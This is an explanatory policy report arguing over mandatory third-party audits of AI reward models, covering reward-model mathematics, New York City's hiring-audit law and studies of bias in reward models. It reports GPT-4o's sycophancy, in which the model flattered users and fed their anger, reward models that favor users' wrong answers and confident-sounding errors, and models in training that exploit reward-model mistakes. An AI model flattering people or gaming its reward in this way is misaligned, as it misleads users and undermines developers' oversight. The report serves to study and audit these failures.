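# Mandatory third-party audits of reward models in frontier AI training

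## Reward models and what an attribute audit would check

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, the reward, meant to reflect how good the answer is. AI developers use it to train a second model, the one the public uses, by adjusting that model until its answers get high rewards. If the reward model gives higher rewards for something nobody intended, such as complimenting the user, the trained model will tend to do it more. An attribute audit tests for these unintended increases in reward. A mandatory third-party audit would legally require developers of the most capable systems, usually called frontier developers, to let outsiders run the test.

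In 2023, the researcher Nathan Lambert called on OpenAI, Anthropic or another leading developer to open its reward models to researchers, in Interconnects' *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models*. He wrote that outsiders had never had substantive access to these models. He guessed that companies might think nobody would use the access, or might fear that rivals would use it to copy their models. A legal duty to allow audits has to specify far more than the voluntary access Lambert wanted, beginning with what the auditor would examine.

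### From comparisons to a score

Reward models are trained on preference data, a large collection of prompts, each with two answers and a record of which one a judge preferred. *Lecture 2* of Lambert's course on training methods gives a typical pair, in which the prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One answer explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other is a vague remark about light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff." The judge prefers the first.

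The judge can be a person or another AI system. Preference data is noisy and often relies on AI judges, according to *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes human verdicts as shaped by instructions, time pressure and culture, and warns that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. If enough labelers do that, the reward model will learn to reward confidence too, even though no one at the company chose this.

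To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually take a language model and add a small output layer that produces a single number. They then fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for predicting the outcome of paired comparisons:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of the two answers, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. Suppose the physics answer gets a reward of 2.0 and the vague one gets 1.0. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a judge would choose the physics answer about 73% of the time. During training, the penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the judge's actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the judge chose the physics answer and 1.31 if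 the judge chose the vague one. Training adjusts the rewards to lower the average penalty over a large number of pairs.

The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so rewards of 12.0 and 11.0 give the same 73% as 2.0 and 1.0. A reward has no natural zero, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the reward model as a proxy built from comparisons and cautions against reading its raw score as an absolute value. Auditors therefore have to work with differences, because they can learn nothing from one answer's reward alone or from the ratio of two rewards (2.0 is double 1.0, while 12.0 is only 9% above 11.0).

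The formula is also a simplification. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several of its limits, including that it cannot represent a tie and that it reduces every dimension of quality to one number. The second limit matters most for an attribute audit, because an answer's reward might come from its accuracy, its caution or its pleasant tone, and the number doesn't show how much each contributed.

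Once the reward model exists, the developer puts it to work. The model in training writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely in future. In Lambert's notation the aim is to maximize

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[r_\theta(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The left-hand term is the average reward that the trained model $\pi$ receives for its answers $y$ to prompts $x$. The right-hand term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the developer sets its strength with $\beta$. In rejection sampling, a simpler method, the developer generates several answers to each prompt, keeps those with the highest rewards and trains on them. With both methods, a small bias in the scores affects every answer in the training run, though how much it changes the finished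 model depends on many other factors.

### What an attribute audit measures

An attribute is a describable feature of an answer, such as its length, or of the person the answer concerns, such as the gender of the employee in a reference letter. The attribute effect is the change in reward when one attribute changes and everything else stays as fixed as possible. To estimate it, an auditor builds matched pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt that differ, as far as possible, only in that attribute. The reward model scores both answers, and the auditor subtracts one reward from the other and repeats this over many prompts.

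Flattery is one example. A user asks for comments on a business plan, and two answers point out the same weaknesses, but one opens by calling the user's thinking brilliant. If the reward model scores the flattering answer 0.5 points higher, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a predicted 62% chance that judges would choose it, although the advice is identical. A compliment that added 1.2 points would lift the vague answer about the sky above the one with the physics. These figures are made up, but the problem has occurred in practice. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it flattered users.

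Length is harder to judge because longer answers get higher scores partly for a legitimate reason. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, an answer with more information is more likely to contain what the annotator wanted. An auditor could test for the rest of the effect by padding an answer with words that add no information and checking whether the reward still rises.

Researchers have already run roughly this kind of test on dialect. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) compared the rewards for replies in African American Language with the rewards for replies in white mainstream English. The reward models generally favored the mainstream reply even when the user's prompt was in African American Language, so training on those rewards would steer the conversation away from the user's dialect. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) measured the gap in reward between standard American English texts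 and their African American English equivalents. The gap would average zero if only meaning counted, but for most of the reward models it did not. In every model, the direction of the gap also varied by type of task, so an auditor who reported only one average across all tasks could have missed sizable dialect effects in opposite directions.

An attribute audit measures the size and direction of an attribute's effect on the reward score, but somebody else has to supply the standard for judging whether that effect is a fault. Most people would want a courteous answer to score above a rude one with the same content, and a developer may have good reasons to favor brevity.

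### Audits by insiders, contractors and outsiders

"Audit" covers very different relationships between the examiner and the examined. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the people and organizations that audit algorithms, sorts them by contract:

- In a first-party audit, a company's own staff examine its system. They have the best access, but the public rarely sees the results. Amazon's internal review of a hiring algorithm, which found that it discriminated against women, came to light in 2018 after the company had dropped the tool.
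- In a second-party audit, a contractor examines the system.
- In a third-party audit, the examiner has no contract with the company and owes it nothing. The standard example is the news organization ProPublica, which showed that a risk score in use in criminal justice wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones.

People do not use the label "third-party audit" consistently. When the hiring-software firm pymetrics promoted a study of its product as a third-party audit, many researchers objected in an open letter because the firm had paid for the study and several of its employees were co-authors. *Who Audits the Auditors?* itself describes New York City's hiring law as a mandate for third-party audits, though that law allows the company that sells the tool to hire the auditor.

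Under the strict definition, a legal mandate could hardly work unless a public body did the auditing, since a private auditor with confidential access will need some contract with the developer. A workable definition for legislation is an examination against a stated standard by a body independent of the developer and its customers. This definition doesn't settle who pays the auditor or whether payment would compromise the auditor's independence.

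### The precedent in New York City

The main legal precedent comes from hiring. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that scores, classifies or ranks job candidates and substantially assists or replaces human judgment. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so a full year could cost an employer just under $550,000. Enforcement began on July 5, 2023.

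The audit compares groups by race and ethnicity, by sex, and by the two combined. Its main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If an employer's tool passes 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8.

Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally take a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The women's ratio is exactly 0.8, so it is not below that threshold. Had the tool passed 39 women, the ratio would have been 0.78. When a group is small, one selection can change the ratio a lot. In the city's own worked example, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.789, and one more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The city's rule lets an auditor leave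 out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as these 17 women do.

Some tools give scores without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample, calculates the share of each group that scored above it, and divides those shares in the same way. This avoids the difficulty with ratios of raw rewards, because being above the median depends only on the order of the scores. But the method still requires groups of people to compare, and most of the answers a reward model scores do not concern anyone whose race or sex an auditor could record. The New York calculation therefore cannot be applied directly to attributes such as flattery or length.

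Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. In the city's example of a tool that scores "culture fit," white applicants have an impact ratio of 0.58, and the law would not stop the employer from using it. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection told employers in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that the law requires no specific action in response to an audit's results, although ordinary anti-discrimination laws still apply.

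The federal rules that New York borrowed from may be withdrawn. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives the US government its legal opinions, concluded that the guidelines containing the four-fifths rule rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers into racial discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination, shares responsibility for the guidelines. By October it had sent the White House a plan to rescind them for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the agency expected to issue a final rule in November 2026, which would take effect in January 2027 and let other agencies keep applying the guidelines. In July the EEOC (2026) also proposed abolishing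 the EEO-1 report, the form from which Local Law 144 takes its race and sex categories. A drafter would do better to write categories and thresholds into the new law than to refer to federal ones.

### What a drafter has to settle

A law on reward models would have to answer seven questions, and the order matters because each answer narrows the next.

1. Which training signals does the duty cover? Developers also train on user ratings, on automatic checks such as whether a program runs, and on the verdicts of AI graders, which are language models that score answers according to written instructions. A law that named only reward models would miss all of these. In New York, employers decide for themselves whether their tools fall under the law, and few have published an audit.
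2. Which attributes must the auditor test, and who chooses them? New York could copy race and sex from a federal form. No such form exists for flattery or political slant.
3. How should the auditor measure an effect, and how large must it be before it matters? Part of the answer depends on how much of a tilt in the reward reaches the trained model.
4. What may the auditor see? The options run from the reward model itself, through a service that returns scores for answers the auditor submits, down to the developer's own test results.
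5. How can the law keep developers from gaming the audit? A company that knows the matched pairs in advance can train its reward model to score those pairs equally and change nothing else.
6. Who may be an auditor, and who hires and pays them? New York's enforcement agency does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.
7. What must the developer publish, and what happens after a bad result? Under Local Law 144 alone, the employer posts the numbers and may carry on using the tool.

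## Evidence that reward models carry unintended preferences

Requiring audits of reward models is worthwhile only if auditors would find unintended preferences. OpenAI has published accounts of two cases where a reward changed its products in ways the company had not intended. Academics have also run attribute tests on publicly downloadable reward models and repeatedly found effects.

### The GPT-4o update

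On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). AI researchers use "sycophancy" to mean excessive flattery and agreement. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

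OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once, covering such things as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal built from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks of ChatGPT users. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes reward an answer for agreeing with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

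In a hypothetical example, the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.4 points below a plain one, while the thumbs signal scores it 1.0 point above. If the signals are weighted 0.8 and 0.2 respectively, the flattering answer ends up 0.12 points behind. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, it ends up 0.16 points ahead. The main signal penalizes flattery equally in both cases, so an auditor who tested only that signal would miss that training encourages flattery under the new weights.

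OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and the company suspected the combination was to blame. It did not publish a measurement of how much the thumbs signal favored flattering answers, so the case for blaming that signal rests on the judgment of people who could see the training run, which is good evidence, rather than on a test result.

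OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model through fixed sets of questions in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, generally looked good, but none of those it used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy. Its safety evaluations focused mainly on direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of everyone else, and the users seemed to like it. The company should have given that result less weight than it did. Its A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other measures, so a model that had just learned to earn thumbs-up had an advantage.

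The best warning came from in-house experts who had chatted with the model, some of whom said it "felt" slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy in particular. OpenAI launched the model anyway because users had responded positively, a decision it later called wrong. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it, but the company had no test for it.

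### The goblins

OpenAI's other published case is less serious and better documented. In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared in metaphors, and nobody found them especially alarming.

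After GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, some users complained that the word "goblin" was turning up in "almost every conversation," according to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*. OpenAI looked again and found the mentions clustered among people who had selected "Nerdy," an optional ChatGPT personality whose instructions told the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

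The playful instructions could explain some of this without any fault in training. So OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare the model's answers to the same problems during training, some with creature words such as "goblin" and some without. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. If those words had no effect on the reward, one would expect a figure closer to half.

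This was close to an attribute audit, but the answers were not matched pairs. Answers that mention goblins may well be jokier throughout, and the jokes could have raised the score. OpenAI also published only the share of datasets in which answers mentioning creatures scored higher, not how much higher they scored. It did not specify whether the "reward signal" came from a reward model or an AI grader.

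The spread of creature words beyond the Nerdy personality should worry an auditor more. OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the model was given the Nerdy instructions. Yet as training continued, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without those instructions as in answers written with them. An auditor who had skipped the Nerdy reward because it applied to a small optional feature would have missed the source of a change in the whole product.

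OpenAI also described a feedback loop. Developers reuse some of a model's own answers for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, so a habit that one reward encouraged can enter the data for later training. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Although GPT-5.5 never launched with a Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

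### Agreement and dialect in open models

Outsiders can't repeat this exercise on OpenAI's rewards, but they can test open reward models, which developers publish for download. Many are ranked on RewardBench, a public benchmark that measures how often a reward model gives the better answer the higher score.

Reward models can show sycophancy similar to GPT-4o's. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five open reward models, including the leader on the benchmark's second edition. They kept only questions for which a reward model already gave the correct option the highest reward, then added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt. A sound reward model would still favor the correct answer every time. These five favored the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases, with the benchmark leader at 31%.

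When the same researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, the reward models' accuracy at picking those answers fell by 22.6% on average. All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was blunt than when it was hesitant. Training a model on such scores would push it to sound certain whether or not it was right.

*Rejected Dialects*, still the fullest evidence on dialect, tested 17 open models, mainly on 1,843 RewardBench items that each contain a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. The researchers converted these items into African American Language using ten grammatical rules and ten rules for respelling words to reflect pronunciation. Every model was less accurate at picking the better answer on the converted items. Accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models.

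One reward model scored a refusal higher than an answer that supplied a PIN when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" It reversed that ranking when the prompt dropped the verb and the possessive, as African American Language often does.

The researchers also directly compared the rewards for the two versions of each answer using Cohen's d, the average difference divided by the spread in the data. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The effects ranged from 0.44 to 1.03, all in favor of white mainstream English.

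Results were mixed on a second dataset of 2,365 pairs of texts, mostly tweets, in which people had written both versions. Nine models gave significantly higher rewards to the African American Language text, six to the mainstream text, and two showed no significant difference. The tweets came without prompts, however, so the reward models were scoring something unlike a chatbot's answer. The converted texts in the first dataset had the right form, but African American Language speakers rated the naturalness of samples from the respelling method at only 3.01 out of 5, so part of the large effect could be a penalty for awkward writing. The loss of accuracy is somewhat harder to explain this way, because both answers in each pair went through the same conversion. These models seem to handle the dialect worse, but the size of any general penalty for it remains uncertain.

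### Stereotypes that cancel out

Research on social bias also bears directly on how an auditor should report results. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) evaluated 27 models and examined five highly ranked reward models in depth. One of its tests used 2,123 pairs of sentences from StereoSet, an existing dataset. Both sentences in a pair continue the same short context, but one fits a stereotype and the other goes against it. For example, if the context introduces a software engineer, one sentence might call him awkward and the other sociable.

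For each model they took the share $p$ of pairs in which the anti-stereotypical sentence got the higher reward, and reported the log-odds:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Zero means an even split, and a negative number means that the stereotype won more often. This measure depends only on which sentence scored higher, so it allows comparison between reward models whose scores run on different scales. The results for Skywork-8B, one of the most downloaded models in the study, look like this (the percentages follow from the log-odds):

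| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Log-odds | Anti-stereotypical sentence scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 976 | +0.289 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | +0.416 | 60% |
| Occupation | 827 | −0.315 | 42% |
| Gender | 242 | −0.560 | 36% |
| All pairs | 2,123 | −0.037 | 49% |

The model scored the gender stereotype higher in nearly two-thirds of pairs, but its preference against racial stereotypes offset this in the overall score. An auditor who published only that score, shown in the bottom row, would report a neutral model. All five models favored gender stereotypes to some degree, and four favored occupational ones. The results for race and religion mostly went the other way, though the religion finding is weak because it rests on 78 pairs and was statistically distinguishable from zero in only one of the five models.

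The pattern mostly held in the larger group of 16 dedicated reward models. Twelve significantly favored gender stereotypes, 12 favored occupational ones, and none significantly favored the reverse in either category. On race, seven favored the stereotypical sentence and seven favored the anti-stereotypical one. Among the models with RewardBench scores, the seven that favored the anti-stereotypical sentence scored highest. Developers of the best models may have worked on racial bias but not gender bias. The study can't confirm this, because the relationship between score and racial preference largely disappears among models built on the same underlying language model.

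WinoGender, a different test of gender, gave different results. It uses sentences about people in various occupations, paired so that only the pronoun changes. Skywork-8B scored the male version higher in about 73% of cases, while another of the five, Eurus-RM-7B, scored the female version higher in about 65%. A third, ArmoRM-8B, favored each version almost equally often, but on StereoSet it had the strongest tilt toward gender stereotypes of all five. Favoring male pronouns and favoring gender stereotypes are separate things, so an auditor who ran only one of these tests and announced a verdict on "gender bias" would be misleading people.

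The wording of the prompt also mattered. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an explicit instruction to complete the WinoGender sentence, between 9% and 32% of the individual verdicts changed. Skywork-8B's preference for male pronouns fell from 73% to about 61% but did not reverse. On StereoSet, a similar instruction reversed the overall result for InternLM2-7B, which had looked like the best of the five models at avoiding stereotypes. InternLM2-7B had also scored an irrelevant sentence above a relevant but stereotypical one in 56% of cases, while the other four models scored the relevant sentence higher at least 87% of the time. A developer who aims only for a good stereotype score could therefore end up with a reward model that favors irrelevant responses.

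### Values inherited from the base model

Some unintended preferences evidently come from the base model, the language model that a developer converts into a reward model, rather than from the people who compared the answers. Work led by Brian Christian at the University of Oxford shows that the base model's own leanings survive the conversion.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or a fragment of one, and these models have between about 128,000 and 256,000 of them. Two models from the same developer produced very different rankings. Variations on "love" dominated the top of the list for the model built on Gemma, Google's open language model, while "freedom" came first for the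 model built on Llama, Meta's open language model.

Christian and colleagues also compared the models with people, using a website where 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. "Black people" ranked about 203rd among more than 7,000 items for the users and 6,591st on average for the reward models. The researchers suspect a side effect of safety training, in which names of identity groups often appear in the answers that labelers reject. The comparison is rough because the website's users were not a representative sample and saw pictures, while the reward models had only a single phrase without context. Still, the lack of pictures seems unlikely to explain a drop of more than 6,000 places.

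*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, compared reward models using lists of words that psychologists associate with agency, meaning individual achievement ("success," "skills"), and with communion, meaning relationships ("friends," "love"). On 27 prompts asking for the best thing, reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on another 27 prompts that asked for the worst thing. The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43, approaching medium. The Llama and Gemma language models showed the same split before they were made into reward models.

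To test whether preference data would remove the difference between reward models built on Llama and Gemma, the researchers trained their own on both base models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. That number is achievable, but when the researchers tried a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen, its gap with the others persisted even at 100,000. A pair of existing models whose developer had used more than 630,000 comparisons also kept a striking gap, possibly because the training method was designed to preserve more of the base model.

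Two reward models trained on the same preference data can have different leanings, such as a preference for the word "freedom." That preference isn't a defect, but the finding matters for audits because it means that checking the data isn't enough. A law that only required developers to disclose and check their preference data would be cheaper to follow, but it would rest on the assumption that a reward model reflects what people told it. Somebody has to test the reward model itself.

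### From open models to private ones

All of these outside tests used open models. Christian and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no major laboratory had openly released a reward model. This is true of the companies that a mandate would target, but slightly too strong as a general claim, since several of the models in the dialect study came from the Allen Institute for AI, a well-known nonprofit laboratory. The reward models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are private. Anthropic's published auditing experiment doesn't show whether these models have unintended preferences, because the company had planted the flaw for its auditors to find.

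One cannot infer the direction of any particular effect in the private models from the results for the open ones. The open models differed on male and female pronouns, and their rankings of the same items in the one-word tests often diverged widely. A frontier developer with better data might have removed the tilt toward gender stereotypes, or might have a worse one.

The private models probably have some unintended effects too, because they use the same basic method of fitting scores to comparisons. Larger models don't obviously avoid the problem. One of the five models in the stereotype study has 70 billion parameters, about nine times as many as Skywork-8B, and it also favored gender stereotypes. When Christian and colleagues compared Llama and Gemma language models of various sizes, the gap between "freedom" and "love" generally grew with model size. The two OpenAI episodes happened despite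 the resources of a frontier developer. They are the only direct evidence here from inside such a company, and OpenAI chose which episodes to publish.

### Leaving it to the developers

OpenAI found these faults, fixed them and disclosed them publicly without any law requiring it. In the case of GPT-4o, this is a fairly strong argument against mandatory audits. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, watched how people used the model over the weekend, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began the full withdrawal on Monday. An outside auditor probably could not have moved faster. An audit could have helped only before the launch, and OpenAI had released five major GPT-4o updates in about a year, so auditing each one would have meant an audit roughly every ten weeks. The company also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behavior problems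 block a launch, but those promises covered tests of the trained model, not of the reward signals.

OpenAI took much longer to trace the goblins. It measured the increase in November but did not connect it to the Nerdy reward until after GPT-5.4 came out in March, about four months later. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but it still had to add an instruction for GPT-5.5 in Codex. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, barred the model from mentioning goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

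Most of the four months seem to have passed before anyone thought to compare the rewards for answers with and without creatures. Once OpenAI did, the Nerdy signal "stood out immediately," so the difficulty of the test did not cause the delay. A routine check of reward signals would address that delay.

It is less clear whether a legal audit would have been that check. An auditor with a fixed list of attributes to test could have caught the sycophancy, which OpenAI's standard already named, but no regulator would have put goblins on the list. Finding them would have taken an open-ended search for whatever the high-scoring answers had in common. The goblins were harmless, so they matter to a legislator mainly because a more serious preference could spread in the same way, from a narrow reward to the whole product and then into the next model's training data.

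OpenAI's record is also not very reassuring because flattery and goblins are conspicuous, and in both cases people noticed something odd while talking to the model. A user whose dialect lowers the quality of an answer sees only that answer and has nothing to compare it with. Nor can someone easily tell that they got a slightly more stereotyped story than another person would have. A developer that relies on complaints will therefore rarely find or fix such effects.

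Developers' fixes for known biases also need checking. Reward models have been known for years to favor long answers, and makers of newer open models curated their data to stop rewarding length. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on grade-school mathematics, using correct solutions of about 170 words, padded versions of about 480 words, and incorrect solutions of about 180 words. An older model favored the padded answers. Several of the newer ones had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a related problem.

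*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that suppressing one unintended preference can redirect training toward others correlated with it. It identifies sycophancy and expressed confidence as the most likely replacements when the suppressed preference is for length. A developer that checked only whether its reward model still favored long answers would record a success even if training had shifted toward one of these other preferences.

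## Deciding which training signals the duty covers

Local Law 144 covers hiring software that serves to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, and much of the trouble with the law comes from that phrase. The city's enforcement agency had to explain it, and the Rules of the City of New York offer three alternatives. A tool's output might be a score, a tag or a ranking, and the law applies if the employer does any of the following:

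- relies on the output alone and considers nothing else;
- uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other; or
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a human decision.

These tests all depend on how the employer uses the tool. Suppose two employers lease the same résumé-scoring program. One bases its decisions 40% on the score, 30% on the interview and 30% on references, so it needs an audit. The other gives the interview 40% and the score 30%, so it needs no audit as long as the score never overrules anything.

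The weight test also has odd results because it depends on a score's rank among the criteria and ignores the size of its weight. The law would cover a score worth 20% alongside eight other criteria worth 10% each, but not a score worth 49% next to an interview worth 51%.

In its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, the research institute Data & Society argued that the draft rule was too narrow because the City Council had meant to cover every tool that substantially assisted a hiring decision. The final rule also leaves out other uses. The department told employers that they need no audit to scan a résumé bank or invite people to apply, since those people have not yet applied for a specific job.

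### What 155 students could find

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes a search for the audits by 155 Cornell University students in the autumn of 2023, a few months after enforcement began. Wright, Muenster and colleagues, who organized the search, chose 391 employers, mainly from firms that had recently hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on two job sites as a determined applicant might. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

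The sample yielded 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give candidates. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had posted both.

Nobody knows how many of the 391 employers had to comply, so the 18 that posted audits can't be read as a compliance rate of 5%. An employer without a posted audit might not use such a tool, might never have heard of the law, might have decided that the law didn't cover its tool, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have an audit and be keeping it private to avoid lawsuits, or have posted it somewhere obscure. A missing notice might have gone out by email. Some of these employers would be breaking the law and others would not, but the public can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this situation null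 compliance, a term that describes what the public can know and doesn't accuse any particular employer.

The employers' replies suggest how much the law's coverage depended on the definition. Of the 26 that answered the email, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and some may well have been right. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had kept them out of hiring for New York jobs. Another employer, which the researchers found through the search, had posted an audit under a long disclaimer saying that its tool didn't really fall under the law.

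Discretion may also have distorted the published numbers. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of that rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. The published numbers are what one would expect if employers had hidden bad results, though *Null Compliance* can't prove that they did.

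The students in the study didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that came afterward. Firms that hire Cornell graduates are also not typical of the city. A bigger and better sample would give a better count of posted audits, but there would still be no denominator for calculating a rate.

### Employers had the duty, vendors had the data

Most employers that use these tools lease them from vendors, who train and maintain the models. Vendors have no duty to audit. They may commission an audit, and the city lets several employers pool their data for one, but employers remain responsible.

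The city did this because it has much more power over employers within its borders than over a software company based elsewhere, and because employment discrimination law is mostly about what an employer does to a worker. The result was still awkward, because the employer and the auditor it hires usually can't see the model's inner workings or training data.

The duty has to fall on the developer that trained the model. A law on reward models would repeat the mistake if it put the duty on companies that build products on someone else's AI system. A bank that runs its customer service on a frontier model, for example, never sees the rewards that shaped it.

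New York doesn't seem to have fixed its definition in 2026. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect the city's own employees, and it adopts the existing definition by reference. In late August the enforcement agency's page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still directed employers to the 2021 law and mentioned no amendment. The agency's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) lists planned changes to the chapter of city rules that contains the hiring-tool rule, but these cover subjects such as hidden fees, subscriptions and funeral prices, not hiring tools.

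### The signals in current training

Null compliance could easily happen with reward models, because a developer can train on signals that do the same job under another name. A drafter has to think about at least five kinds:

- Trained reward models.
- AI graders, working from a rubric (a list of criteria) or a constitution (a written statement of how the model should behave).
- User ratings, such as the thumbs-up clicks that OpenAI added to GPT-4o's training.
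- Automatic checks, which run a program against tests or compare a mathematical answer with the known one.
- Direct preference optimization and related methods, which adjust the trained model straight from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. There is no separate reward model to examine, although an auditor can calculate an implied reward from the trained model.

The mix of training signals has shifted quickly. According to its 2024 report, Meta trained its Llama 3 models with a fairly traditional recipe, in which a reward model picked the best of several answers for fine-tuning and direct preference optimization followed. The Chinese company DeepSeek relied much more on automatic checks for its R1 model, released in January 2025. DeepSeek said it avoided reward models for mathematics and code because a model in training can learn to exploit their mistakes. It kept reward models for helpfulness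 and safety, but according to the version of its report that *Nature* published in September 2025, it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its second round of reinforcement learning.

Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, described a different approach in its July 2025 report on Kimi K2. For open-ended questions, the model compared its own answers using written rubrics, one of which was meant to keep it from favoring answers that open by complimenting the user. Moonshot acknowledged that its rubrics might favor answers that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous. An audit should measure this kind of attribute effect, which in this case would come from an AI grader.

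Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, show how much such a grader can do. They used an AI model to turn the constitution that Anthropic publishes for Claude into 329 rubric items, such as whether an answer overstates its certainty, and kept 89 of them for their experiments. They worked with three open models of 12 to 20 billion parameters. Each model scored candidate answers on the rubric and also ranked them. The researchers then fitted a weight to each item so that the weighted sum of scores predicted the rankings:

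$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{89} w_k\, s_k(x,y)$$

Here $s_k$ is the answer's score on item $k$ and $w_k$ is that item's weight. For each prompt, they picked the answer with the highest $R$ and trained the model to imitate it.

Next, the researchers raised the weight on conservative argument and lowered the weight on liberal argument by the same amount, keeping the prompts, candidate answers and training method the same. All three trained models moved toward conservative positions, including on political topics that the researchers had left out of the training data. So a developer could change a model's politics by editing two numbers, without collecting new human judgments or running any reinforcement learning.

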